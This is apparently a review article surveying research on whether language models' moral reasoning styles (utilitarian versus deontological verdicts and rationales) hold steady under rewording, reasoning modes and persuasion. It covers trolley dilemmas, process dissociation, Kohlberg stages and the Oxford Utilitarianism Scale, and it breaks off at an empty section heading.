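# Stability of language models' moral reasoning style under prompting and fine-tuning

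## What a moral reasoning style is and how its stability can be tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Companies train such models to serve as assistants, and people ask them questions about right and wrong. A model's moral reasoning style is the recurring pattern in its verdicts on moral dilemmas and the reasons it gives for them. Models' answers to researchers' dilemmas often form such a pattern. One model mostly favours whichever option saves more lives, while another follows a rule against killing. Many models change their answers when the question is reworded.

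The cause of such a pattern is open to dispute. Training may have given the model a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) that shows across many prompts. Alternatively, the model may construct each answer from the prompt, in which case changing the prompt could make the pattern disappear. Experiments on the question mostly use a small set of related philosophical examples.

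### Two trolley cases

The philosopher Philippa Foot first drew attention to the runaway trolley problem, and *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) reworked it into the version that most studies now use. A trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge above the track next to a heavy man, and can save the five only by pushing him off to his death, which will stop the trolley. Although both actions kill one person to save five, most people think it right to throw the switch and wrong to push the man, as a New Statesman column (2025) notes.

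Utilitarian judgment assesses an act by the total welfare it produces. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. In both dilemmas, utilitarian judgment favours acting, because four more people survive. Deontological judgment assesses an act by duties, rights and rules that hold even when breaking them would bring a better outcome. On that view, the man on the bridge has a right not to be pushed, however many people are below.

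A deontologist can still permit the switch. Thomson considered drawing the line by whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand. The bystander at the switch could, because an empty side track would work just as well. The person on the footbridge could not, and neither could a surgeon who wants to cut up a healthy visitor and give his organs to five dying patients. The surgeon therefore uses his victim as a means, while the death at the switch is a side effect. Thomson herself thought this test too simple. If the side track loops back toward the five, so that only the one workman's body stops the trolley, the bystander does need him, yet she believed that the bystander may still turn the trolley. A model's "yes" at the switch therefore fits either theory, and the footbridge case separates them more sharply.

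The verdict is the answer to a dilemma: act or do not act, permissible or not. The rationale is the reasons a model states for its verdict, before or after giving it. Two models might both refuse to push the man, one because he has a right not to be used and the other because a society that tolerated such killings would be frightened and unhappy. Only the second rationale is about outcomes. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch between verdicts and rationales when they put 640 trolley-style vignettes to a range of models and sorted the stated reasons into sixteen kinds. They classed appeals to the equal value of every life as deontological, yet the models that made such appeals more often also tended to save the larger group. They caution that a model may not base its answer on the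 reasoning it writes out.

### Separating two inclinations

A model that says it is permissible to push one person to their death to save five may give great weight to the five lives, or it may merely have little objection to killing the one. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, describe the same ambiguity in tests on people, where a high "utilitarian" score can come from strong utilitarian tendencies, weak deontological ones, or both. Asking more questions of the same type does not help, because the two theories favor opposite answers in every question and a single scale measures only the relative strength of the two tendencies.

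Psychologists partly address this problem with process dissociation, a technique from memory research that Conway and Gawronski (2013) applied to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. It pairs each dilemma with a near copy in which the sacrifice no longer leads to a better outcome. In *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) give the example of a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. This case is incongruent because swerving is wrong under deontology but acceptable under utilitarianism. In the congruent copy, a group of children replaces the old woman, and swerving is wrong under both theories.

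The method then assumes a simple sequence. With probability U the utilitarian inclination settles the answer, which means rejecting the harm in a congruent case and accepting it in an incongruent one. When it does not settle the answer, the deontological inclination leads to rejection with probability D. If neither applies, the respondent accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

P(harm rejected, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

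P(harm rejected, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one isolates U, and dividing the lower one by 1 − U isolates D:

U = P(harm rejected, congruent) − P(harm rejected, incongruent)

D = P(harm rejected, incongruent) / (1 − U)

A model that rejects the harm in 90% of congruent cases and 40% of incongruent ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a D of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A second model that rejects 50% of the congruent harms and 40% of the incongruent ones has a U of 0.1 and a D of about 0.44. A test with only classic dilemmas would give the two models identical scores, since both accept the sacrifice 60% of the time. The paired cases show that the first model responds strongly to whether the sacrifice does any good, while the second barely does and accepts half of the harms that neither theory would allow.

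Experiments support treating U and D separately. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a distracting mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Ludwig and colleagues found that people showed higher D and lower U when the harm was a means to the rescue than when it was a side effect. The usual measure, the percentage of "utilitarian" answers, had not shown that both differed.

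The scores still need careful interpretation. A model that rejects every harm put to it gets U = 0 and D = 1, the profile of a perfect deontologist, even if its developer has simply trained it to turn down violent proposals. A respondent who always gives the utilitarian answer has U = 1, but D is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ten dilemmas of each type to measure people after conversations with a chatbot, and had to drop participants with wholly utilitarian answers for this reason. Kunnari and colleagues, with data from 1,010 people, found that both scores were far less reliable for individuals than accepted standards require. Part of the problem is that the formulas give equal weight to very different dilemmas, such as whether to kill a young Hitler to prevent a world war. A researcher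 can reduce random error by putting each dilemma to a model hundreds of times, but this doesn't correct for a poorly chosen set of dilemmas.

### What a sacrificial verdict measures

Kahane (2015) raises the more basic objection, in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, that endorsing a sacrifice may have little to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians care impartially about everyone's welfare, including that of strangers abroad, and reject every rule that stands in the way of maximizing it. Someone who would push the man has set aside only the rule against harming him. Kahane points out that this is compatible with strict views on lying or property, and even with egoism. Ordinary morality also gives weight to the number of people affected, without requiring anyone to maximize anything. Foot and Thomson devised the trolley cases to settle a question within deontological ethics, so it would be a little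 surprising if they were the best way to detect utilitarians.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who endorse sacrificing one person to save others also show more impartial concern for others. In their first study, 194 participants in the United States answered four dilemmas, including the footbridge dilemma. Those who endorsed the sacrifices scored somewhat higher on a psychopathy questionnaire (a correlation of 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and were more lenient about business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). Across their studies, they found no association between endorsing sacrifices and impartial concern for others.

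Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, replied with seven studies. Philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices, so the verdicts have some connection with the theory. When they applied process dissociation to lay people, antisocial traits were associated with a weaker D, not a stronger U. This answers much of Kahane's evidence, because it traces the link with psychopathy to a lack of objection to harm, but it does not establish impartiality. Conway and colleagues call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the motive, so their claim is weaker than the one Kahane disputes. Kunnari and colleagues also cite work in which U did not correlate positively with belief in a duty to maximize the good.

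The same caution makes sense when interpreting models' answers. A "utilitarian verdict" on the footbridge dilemma shows only which option the model endorsed. Researchers have to test separately whether the model would also advise a user to give money to distant strangers, or to lie when a lie would do some good.

### How a model is made and where a prompt acts

Any claim that training produced a style needs some account of the training, which happens in stages that each change the model's weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Some developers then add mid-training, which is further training on selected documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, generally through a mixture of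 methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses its developers want. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way of doing this. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more likely.

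A system prompt, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged. It is text that a developer places before the user's messages, for instance to give the model a role or a set of rules, and the model processes it together with those messages. Deleting the system prompt removes its influence. Researchers can also directly edit the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text.

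### Four questions about stability

"Is the style stable?" runs together at least four questions, and each calls for a different experiment.

- Does the pattern survive rewording? The researcher keeps the moral conflict and changes the phrasing, the order of the options or some incidental detail. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes.
- Does it survive instruction? Here the researcher asks the model to answer as a strict Kantian, say, or as a hospital administrator. Steerability is how far such a request moves the answers away from the default, which is what the model answers when nobody has requested a persona or an ethical theory.
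- Does a trained change carry over to untrained cases? After fine-tuning a model toward one theory on one kind of dilemma, the researcher tests it on other kinds.
- Does it last through further training? The researcher trains the model again, perhaps on material that has nothing to do with ethics, and repeats the test.

A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. A model might endorse throwing the switch in a hundred different wordings, and so have a flip rate of zero, yet argue fluently against it as soon as a user asks for a Kantian opinion. That change of sides is only weak evidence against a default, because a person with firm views can also argue the other side in a debate. A model might also ignore every persona it is assigned and still reverse its verdict when the order of the answer options changes from "yes or no" to "no or yes".

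Rewording prompts and giving the model instructions don't change its weights, so these tests can't measure how much training it would take to change its moral reasoning style. A default style that holds under every prompt tried so far could still change after fine-tuning on a modest set of new examples.

Fine-tuning on trolley stories might teach a model to pick the larger group whenever a vehicle is out of control. The model would then do very well on reworded trolley stories, without any carry-over to its advice about lying. Human evidence gives no reason to assume carry-over. Kahane reports that people who set aside the rule against harm in sacrificial dilemmas are no more likely than others to set aside rules about lying. A change that does carry over could still fade during extensive later training, while a narrow habit could last through it if the new data never touch that habit.

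### Two readings of the same answers

On one reading, a model has a latent disposition toward certain verdicts, and prompts reveal it more or less well. Himmelreich (2026) built his study, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, on this logic, putting the two trolley cases to four OpenAI models in several wordings. He insists, however, that the existence of a stable disposition is itself a hypothesis. If different wordings produce the same verdict, the hypothesis gains support. If they do not, there may be a specific cause, such as a phrasing that sounds like a request for personal advice and triggers a refusal. Such a refusal could hide a disposition without being evidence that none exists.

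The rival reading, which Himmelreich calls eliminativist, does not posit the disposition. On this reading, models construct their answers in context, and different prompts trigger different ways of reasoning. He concludes that he cannot decide between the two readings from his data, since he observes only behaviour.

An eliminativist can accept that something in the weights turns prompts into answers while denying that the weights contain a general leaning toward one ethical theory. This reading easily explains verdicts that flip. It has more difficulty explaining why very different prompts keep producing the same verdict, although a defender can reply that the training texts mostly approve of throwing the switch in the trolley problem and that the model reproduces this familiar answer. The dispositional reading has more difficulty with verdicts that flip. Its defender can blame every awkward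 result on a bad prompt, but unless that explanation leads to a prediction that could fail, no experiment would ever count against the disposition. Intermediate positions include the persona selection model, on which training selects and refines one character among the many that a base model can imitate.

A steady score alone would not settle the dispute. Ludwig and colleagues think that even in people, U and D each reflect the joint effect of several processes rather than a single faculty. Evidence from inside the model and from changes to its weights is more direct, especially when a change made with one set of cases alters verdicts on quite different cases. The answer may also vary by subject, since a model could have a firm disposition about killing but nothing comparable about fairness or promises.

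## Surveys of models' default verdicts and the reasons they give

The simplest way to look for a moral reasoning style is to survey models' default verdicts and the reasons they give. These surveys can show whether a pattern exists and whether it lies in the verdicts, the reasons or both, but they can't measure how much prompting or fine-tuning it would take to change a model's defaults.

### The same model with reasoning off and on

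Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers let customers turn this off or down. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used this setting to compare each of five models with itself: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Each model's weights stay the same, so any difference in its answers comes from the setting or from chance variation.

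The 100 scenarios ranged from trolley problems and harmless taboo violations to policy issues such as autonomous weapons. Each model answered each scenario three times per setting, each time giving a two-way verdict, a short justification and a label for the ethical framework behind its answer. The label options were utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics (what a person of good character would do), care ethics (what relationships and other people's needs require), contractualist (what principles nobody could reasonably reject) and "other".

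Madur measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha for the verdicts was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with reasoning on, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With reasoning off, all five models reached the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Many of these are textbook cases, and Madur acknowledges that the models may have memorized the usual answer.

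The other 21 scenarios included footbridge variants, ticking-bomb torture and heritable gene editing. Alpha for this disputed group was 0.08 with reasoning off, which is close to chance level, mostly because Madur had put every unanimous scenario in the other group. When at least one of five models dissents, at most six of the ten pairs of models can agree, so alpha can hardly exceed 0.2. On average 5.4 pairs agreed, which implies that one model dissented in about 15 of the 21 scenarios and the models split three to two in the rest.

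With reasoning on, alpha for the disputed group rose to 0.23 and the average number of agreeing pairs rose to 6.7. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with no change. A test on the pair counts gave p = 0.026, but Madur notes that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the study's roughly twenty comparisons. Some of the rise would probably appear even if the models answered a second time with reasoning off, because chance dissent must have put a few scenarios in the disputed group. Chance may also help explain why four of the 79 unanimous scenarios gained a dissenter with reasoning on.

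Comparing each model's majority answers in the two settings measures change more directly. The table also lists how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) each model used for reasoning.

| Model | Mean reasoning tokens per answer | Scenarios with a changed verdict | Scenarios with a changed framework label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
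| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur concludes that reasoning more often changes the label for the rationale than the verdict. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a model has six labels to choose from and only two verdicts. Ordinary variation between answers also accounts for part of the change in both. Within a single setting, a model's three answers differed in their verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and in their labels on 4 to 22. Three samples are too few to separate a small effect of reasoning from this variation.

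The amount of reasoning varied eighty-fold, so it is unsafe to rank the models by stability. Claude may have changed only one verdict because it hardly reasoned. Gemini's lowest setting does not fully switch reasoning off, so its results compare very little reasoning with somewhat more. Madur also wrote the scenarios alone, in English, and no independent ethicists checked them, so the percentages might differ for another set of cases.

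The labels the models applied to their own answers are weak evidence about their reasons. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 labelled 41% of its answers deontological and 30% utilitarian, while Gemini labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian. Yet the two models agreed on at least 79 verdicts. All five models labelled their answers to the switch case "utilitarian", but GPT-5.5's justification also included the deontological consideration that the lone worker does not serve as a means as directly as in some other trolley cases. Madur also searched the reasoning texts for terms typical of each framework. The label matched the dominant vocabulary at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but 24% of the time for Claude. Claude's figure covers only 25 of its 286 reasoning texts, because the others contained none of the terms.

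### Reasons before and after the verdict

Researchers can classify the reasons a model states instead of relying on the labels it applies to itself. Samway and colleagues used 640 vignettes in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups contain one to five people and vary in age, gender, fitness and social status. The researchers drew up their sixteen kinds of reason after reading about 100 responses. Half are consequentialist, such as saving more lives or saving those with more years ahead of them, and half are deontological, such as obeying the law or protecting the vulnerable. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified the reasons in each response. It achieved an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean it missed no reasons and assigned none wrongly, when compared with the researchers' own classification of a sample.

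Each model answered in two orders. In one, it reasoned step by step and then chose a group, and in the other, it chose first and explained afterwards. Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, so +1 means wholly consequentialist and −1 wholly deontological. The average score across all models was +0.05 when they reasoned first and +0.23 when they explained afterwards, which means consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the total in the first case and 62% in the second.

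Models' explanations after the choice are clearly more consequentialist than their reasoning before it. The paper's summary describes the earlier reasoning as favouring deontological principles, but its average score is slightly consequentialist, so the label is accurate only by comparison with the later explanations. The label fits some models and subjects better than others. The score before the choice was −0.14, on the deontological side, when the groups differed in gender, and +0.36 when they differed in age, perhaps because people often discuss gender in terms of fairness and age in terms of remaining years. Every model also gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size than when they were not, and this gap was wider in more capable models. An overall average therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the model.

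Whether models reasoned before or after choosing also changed their verdicts. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first, so the two sets of reasons partly defend different choices. A model that has just saved one doctor over five criminals can hardly cite the number of lives, and will more likely mention the doctor's future contribution, which the scheme counts as consequentialist. Samway and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that answers immediately may rely on associations with people's characteristics learned in training, and then construct a justification from outcomes.

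The reasoning a model gives before its verdict is arguably the better guide to its style, because it can influence the verdict, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. Across models, the reasons given before the choice also correlated more strongly with saving the larger group than the reasons given after it. But a correlation across models does not establish that any model acted on its stated reasons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changed the verdicts, so it did more than reveal the reasons for a decision the model would have made anyway. A user who asks for a quick answer gets the other pattern, which is equally part of the model's behaviour.

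On this evidence, neither set of reasons represents the model's style better than the other. The recurring finding is that models appeal more to outcomes when they defend a choice they have already stated. A disposition can be conditional in this way. Someone who is blunt in letters and tactful in person still has settled habits, but an observer who saw only the letters would describe those habits wrongly.

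The kind of reasoning matters as well as its position. Samway and colleagues compared six models built for extended reasoning with ordinary counterparts prompted to think step by step. The reasoning models chose to save the larger group more often in all six pairs and gave more consequentialist reasons in five. Two of the pairs each compared a Qwen 3 model with its reasoning mode on and off, and scores were 0.17 and 0.22 higher with the mode on. Madur, using self-applied labels, found no consistent shift across the five newer models. DeepSeek moved slightly toward "utilitarian", GPT-5.5 used both main labels more often, and the other three barely changed.

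### Changes of framework within an answer

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracks how GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B shift between ethical frameworks within a single response, which a total for each response would not show. Each model judged 1,200 scenarios from three existing collections in four written steps, in which it identified the moral issue, considered intentions and context, evaluated the scenario from multiple perspectives, and formed a final judgment. For every step, a separate model divided 100 points among deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people. A switch occurs when the framework with the most points differs from one step to the next.

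Between 55.4% and 57.7% of transitions were switches, depending on the model, and only 16.4–17.8% of responses kept one leading framework throughout. The reasoning is more stable than these figures suggest, because the leading framework most often received around 35 of the 100 points, so a small change of emphasis can count as a switch. The third step asked for multiple perspectives, and utilitarianism took the lead there in all three models. Huang and colleagues accept that their wording may partly explain this. The models were also more consistent than chance would predict. If the leading framework at each step were drawn at random from the five, 80% of transitions would be switches and fewer than 1% of responses would keep the same leading framework throughout.

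Annotators judged 94% of a sample of switches to be logically justified, and they gave consistent and drifting responses almost identical coherence ratings, about 81 out of 100. Huang and colleagues warn that a single overall rating may have been too coarse to detect a difference. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, confining the four-step reasoning to one assigned framework lowered agreement with the collections' standard answers from 60.8% to 53.4%. A model's style may therefore be a recurring mixture of considerations. A survey that assigns each answer to one category would misdescribe such a style even if it were perfectly stable.

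Huang and colleagues also tested whether a verdict is easier to overturn when the leading moral framework changes during the reasoning. They took 40 responses from Llama and Qwen, half with one leading framework throughout and half with switches, and challenged each in three ways: by recasting the case in terms of consequences, by appealing to authority, and by using emotional manipulation. The models reported a changed judgment in 88.3% of challenges to responses that switched frameworks and 68.3% of challenges to consistent ones.

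Most of the difference came from the argument about consequences, which succeeded against 16 of 20 drifting responses (80%) and 8 of 20 consistent ones (40%). Emotional manipulation succeeded against 85% of drifting responses and 70% of consistent ones. Appeals to authority succeeded against 100% and 95%, so consistency could make little difference there. The reported p-value of 0.015 treats the 120 challenges as independent, although each response contributed three of them. The researchers also did not control which responses drifted, so a difficult scenario could produce both mixed reasons and an easily overturned verdict without either causing the other.

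Even when responses were consistent, roughly two in three challenges succeeded, though this count includes judgments that the model modified without fully reversing. A model can evidently keep to one framework for four steps and still change its judgment when challenged.

### High-minded reasons from every model

The frameworks may shift, but the general tone of the rationales varies very little. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, measured that tone with the theory of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed in 1969. Kohlberg sorted the reasons people give into six stages, which he thought people pass through in order:

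- Stages 1 and 2, the pre-conventional level: avoiding punishment, then serving one's own interests.
- Stages 3 and 4, the conventional level: meeting other people's expectations, then upholding laws and social order.
- Stages 5 and 6, the post-conventional level: respecting rights and social agreements, then following universal ethical principles.

Kohlberg's best-known test case concerns Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he cannot afford. "He might go to prison" is a Stage 1 reason against the theft, and "the law forbids stealing" is a Stage 4 reason. Someone who argues that every person's right to life outranks property has reached the post-conventional level. The theory's many critics accuse it of favouring individualistic cultures, of gender bias and of neglecting intuition and emotion (*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining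 Issues Test*, 2023).

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz and the trolley problem, and had a language model assign a stage to each of more than 600 responses. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses. The estimate they use for people puts about 20% of reasons at those stages and half at Stage 4. Each model's average score was between 5.00 and 6.00, and larger models scored only slightly higher. The prompt made no statistically significant difference. The average was 5.20 for a plain question, 5.48 with a request for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 when the model had to answer as a moral philosopher.

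The researchers' explanation, which they call "moral ventriloquism", is that post-training rewards the language of dignity, rights and universal principles, and models learn that language without the reasoning it normally expresses. As evidence, they cite an apparent mismatch between reasons and choices in some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, which gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. They also argue that a model whose score hardly changes across six different dilemmas cannot be responding to the details of each.

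Parts of this argument are weak. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it, so assigning a stage to an action alone is questionable. A model could also attend closely to each case and still score at the same stage, for example by citing the right to life for Heinz and the duty to keep one's word for a broken promise. The human path of development is also not an obvious standard for a system that learned from adults' writing, since there is little reason to expect such a system to begin with fear of punishment.

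Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation could be circular, because the definitions of the highest stages resemble what developers reward in post-training, and the judging models had such training too. As a partial control, they cite a Qwen model specialized for programming, which they say has a plainer moral vocabulary and lower stage scores than its general-purpose counterparts. Their figures only partly support this, since the programming model averaged 5.33 while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of nearly the same size, had the lowest average, 5.00. Testing base models would show more directly whether post-training is responsible, but none of the 13 models is listed as one.

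The claim that prompting cannot change the stage also goes beyond the experiment. None of the three prompts encouraged a lower-stage answer, and the philosopher role, if anything, encouraged a higher one. The study does give good evidence that models of various sizes and from various developers default to elevated moral language. Even if that language is learned rhetoric, it recurs in the reasons models give, so it is part of their style. It is weak evidence of which moral theory they favour, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can both argue from universal principles.

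### Profiles across several values

Some surveys describe models by the values they emphasize. Moral Foundations Theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, distinguishes concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* compared six language model platforms on these concerns and repeated the test to check whether each model's explanations stayed the same. The profiles were mostly stable over time and mostly similar across models.

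Repeating the same prompts shows that a profile is not an accident of one session. But it is a weak test of a disposition, since a model that builds every answer from the prompt should also answer similarly when it receives the same prompt twice. The similarity between platforms suggests that models from different developers share influences, such as overlapping training texts or similar post-training. It also makes the profile less distinctive of any one model.

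Surveys that offer only utilitarian and deontological answers cannot detect a preference for other values. In *The Morality of Probability*, O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025) gave six American and Chinese models 18 dilemmas, each in a short, medium and long version. Every dilemma had five outcomes, representing utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care and libertarian values, which the models ranked and scored from 0 to 100. All six models rated the care and virtue outcomes as the most moral and scored the libertarian ones lower. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and may have made some values sound more appealing than others.

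When judgments are classified only as utilitarian or deontological, the result can depend heavily on the choice of cases. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios, ranging from pushing a man off a footbridge to lying on a résumé, and found that both models alternated between the two kinds of judgment from one scenario to the next. Most people would probably alternate too, even with a stable outlook. The article also cites work by Cheung and colleagues in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Such a preference would look deontological wherever the utilitarian option requires someone to act.

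### Two leanings behind the word "utilitarian"

Kahane objected to trolley cases because readiness to sacrifice someone reveals little about impartial concern for everyone. To address this, he and other researchers later developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures the two separately. Its items on instrumental harm concern causing harm for a greater good, for instance whether innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage to save more people overall. Its items on impartial beneficence concern making personal sacrifices to help others, for instance whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when effective charities could use it.

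In people, these two attitudes are separate traits. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) summarizes evidence that empathic concern and identification with all humanity go with higher impartial beneficence but lower acceptance of instrumental harm. A committed utilitarian would accept both kinds of statement, but few people do.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scale for 15 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Each model rated the nine original statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), ten times under each of six versions of the instructions. Some versions reversed the order or meaning of the answer options to cancel out any preference for particular positions or numbers. The researchers discarded 5 of the 30 resulting averages because the answers varied too much. Nine of the models gave similar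 results on 90 new statements.

The models mostly rejected instrumental harm. Ten of the 11 usable model averages were below the average of 3.31 for a sample of 282 lay people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 1.53. On impartial beneficence, 11 of 14 model averages were above the lay average of 3.65. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial" morality because it matches neither the public nor any of the philosophical schools they compared.

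Small models supported impartial beneficence much more strongly than large ones, though both rejected instrumental harm. Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 6.14 on impartial beneficence and Mistral 7B averaged 5.58. GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost the same as the lay sample. Claude 3 Opus (3.13) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) scored below the lay sample and on the disagreeing side of the scale's midpoint.

This separation helps explain why surveys disagree about whether models "are utilitarian". A model that rejects instrumental harm but endorses impartial beneficence will seem deontological in a survey full of footbridge and torture dilemmas, and utilitarian in one about charity. Vignettes about self-driving cars may measure neither leaning. The car will hit one group or the other, so choosing to save the larger group doesn't require a willingness to use anyone as a means or to make a sacrifice oneself. A model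 that consistently makes that choice could therefore fall almost anywhere on the Oxford scale.

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, repeated the measurement with six later models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3-0324, and again found low acceptance of instrumental harm and higher endorsement of impartial beneficence. They then reversed both the logic of each statement and the answer scale, so a model that answered consistently should have received the same score as before. Most models' instrumental-harm scores shifted substantially, and some crossed the neutral point. Scores for impartial beneficence moved less than those for instrumental harm, except in Llama-3.1 8B, where they moved more.

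The models' short justifications suggested that they had followed the reversed logic, so misreading is not an obvious explanation. Erisken and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that training against harmful content makes a model react mainly to whichever harm a statement mentions first, which changes when the statement is reversed. If they are right, much of the apparent rejection of instrumental harm is a response to word order, and repeating the original questionnaire could not have revealed this. Most of their six models were small, so the result may not hold for the larger systems in Madur's comparison.

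## Experiments that reword the same dilemma

Most models' scores changed when Erisken and colleagues reversed the statements of a questionnaire. Other researchers have reworded whole dilemmas and measured the flip rate, which is how often a model's answer changes. An answer can flip without a change in moral view, because the new wording may have changed the question or triggered a refusal. Models' answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated.

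### A supposed utilitarian turn

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model built to reason at length before it answers. They asked each model about the switch case 1,000 times, using the prompt "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" followed by an instruction to answer only yes or no and to give the number of deaths. o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99.2% of its answers and GPT-4o in 41.5%. In the footbridge case, o1-mini endorsed pushing the man in 40.1% of its answers, while GPT-4o never did. Pfeffer and colleagues interpreted these differences as a systematic shift in ethical stance.

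Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer directly, and with o3 and o3-mini, which reason first. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so only GPT-4o allows an exact comparison. With the original prompt, the two reasoning models again endorsed pulling the lever far more often (87.2% and 100%) than GPT-4o (30.3%). But GPT-4o-mini did so 99.2% of the time, the same rate as o1-mini, so a model does not need extended reasoning to give the utilitarian answer.

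He then tried three other wordings and collected 100 answers from each model to each one. One reversed the answer options to "No or Yes". Another described the case in full instead of mentioning it by name. The third replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with the impersonal "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of its answers, both with the original wording and with the options reversed. That rose to 100% when the prompt described the case and 99% when the question was impersonal. The other three models stayed between 86% and 100% in all four wordings. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models in the switch case therefore depended on how Pfeffer and colleagues worded the question.

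The footbridge results are less tidy. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that endorsed pushing, rejected pushing and refused to answer.

| Model | Original wording | Options reversed | Case described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 2 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
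| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

Himmelreich considers Pfeffer and colleagues' footbridge finding partly confirmed, since the reasoning models usually endorsed pushing more often than the others. Their answers also varied much more with the wording than the other models' answers did. o3 leaned toward pushing when the prompt described the case and firmly against it when asked whether pushing was permissible. Anyone who thinks you should push the man must also think it permissible, so the permissibility question should get at least as many yes answers. However, the two prompts also differ in whether they describe the case.

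GPT-4o-mini's change of answer was logically consistent, since a person can hold that pushing is permissible but not required. Another test makes it hard to credit the model with drawing this distinction. Himmelreich reworded the switch question as "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and specified that "yes" meant leaving it alone. GPT-4o-mini answered yes 91% of the time, though it had answered yes every time to the original question. A habit of agreeing can't fully explain this, because the model almost always answered no to the other three footbridge prompts. Himmelreich admits that he does not know what to make of the result.

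### Refusals and moral stances

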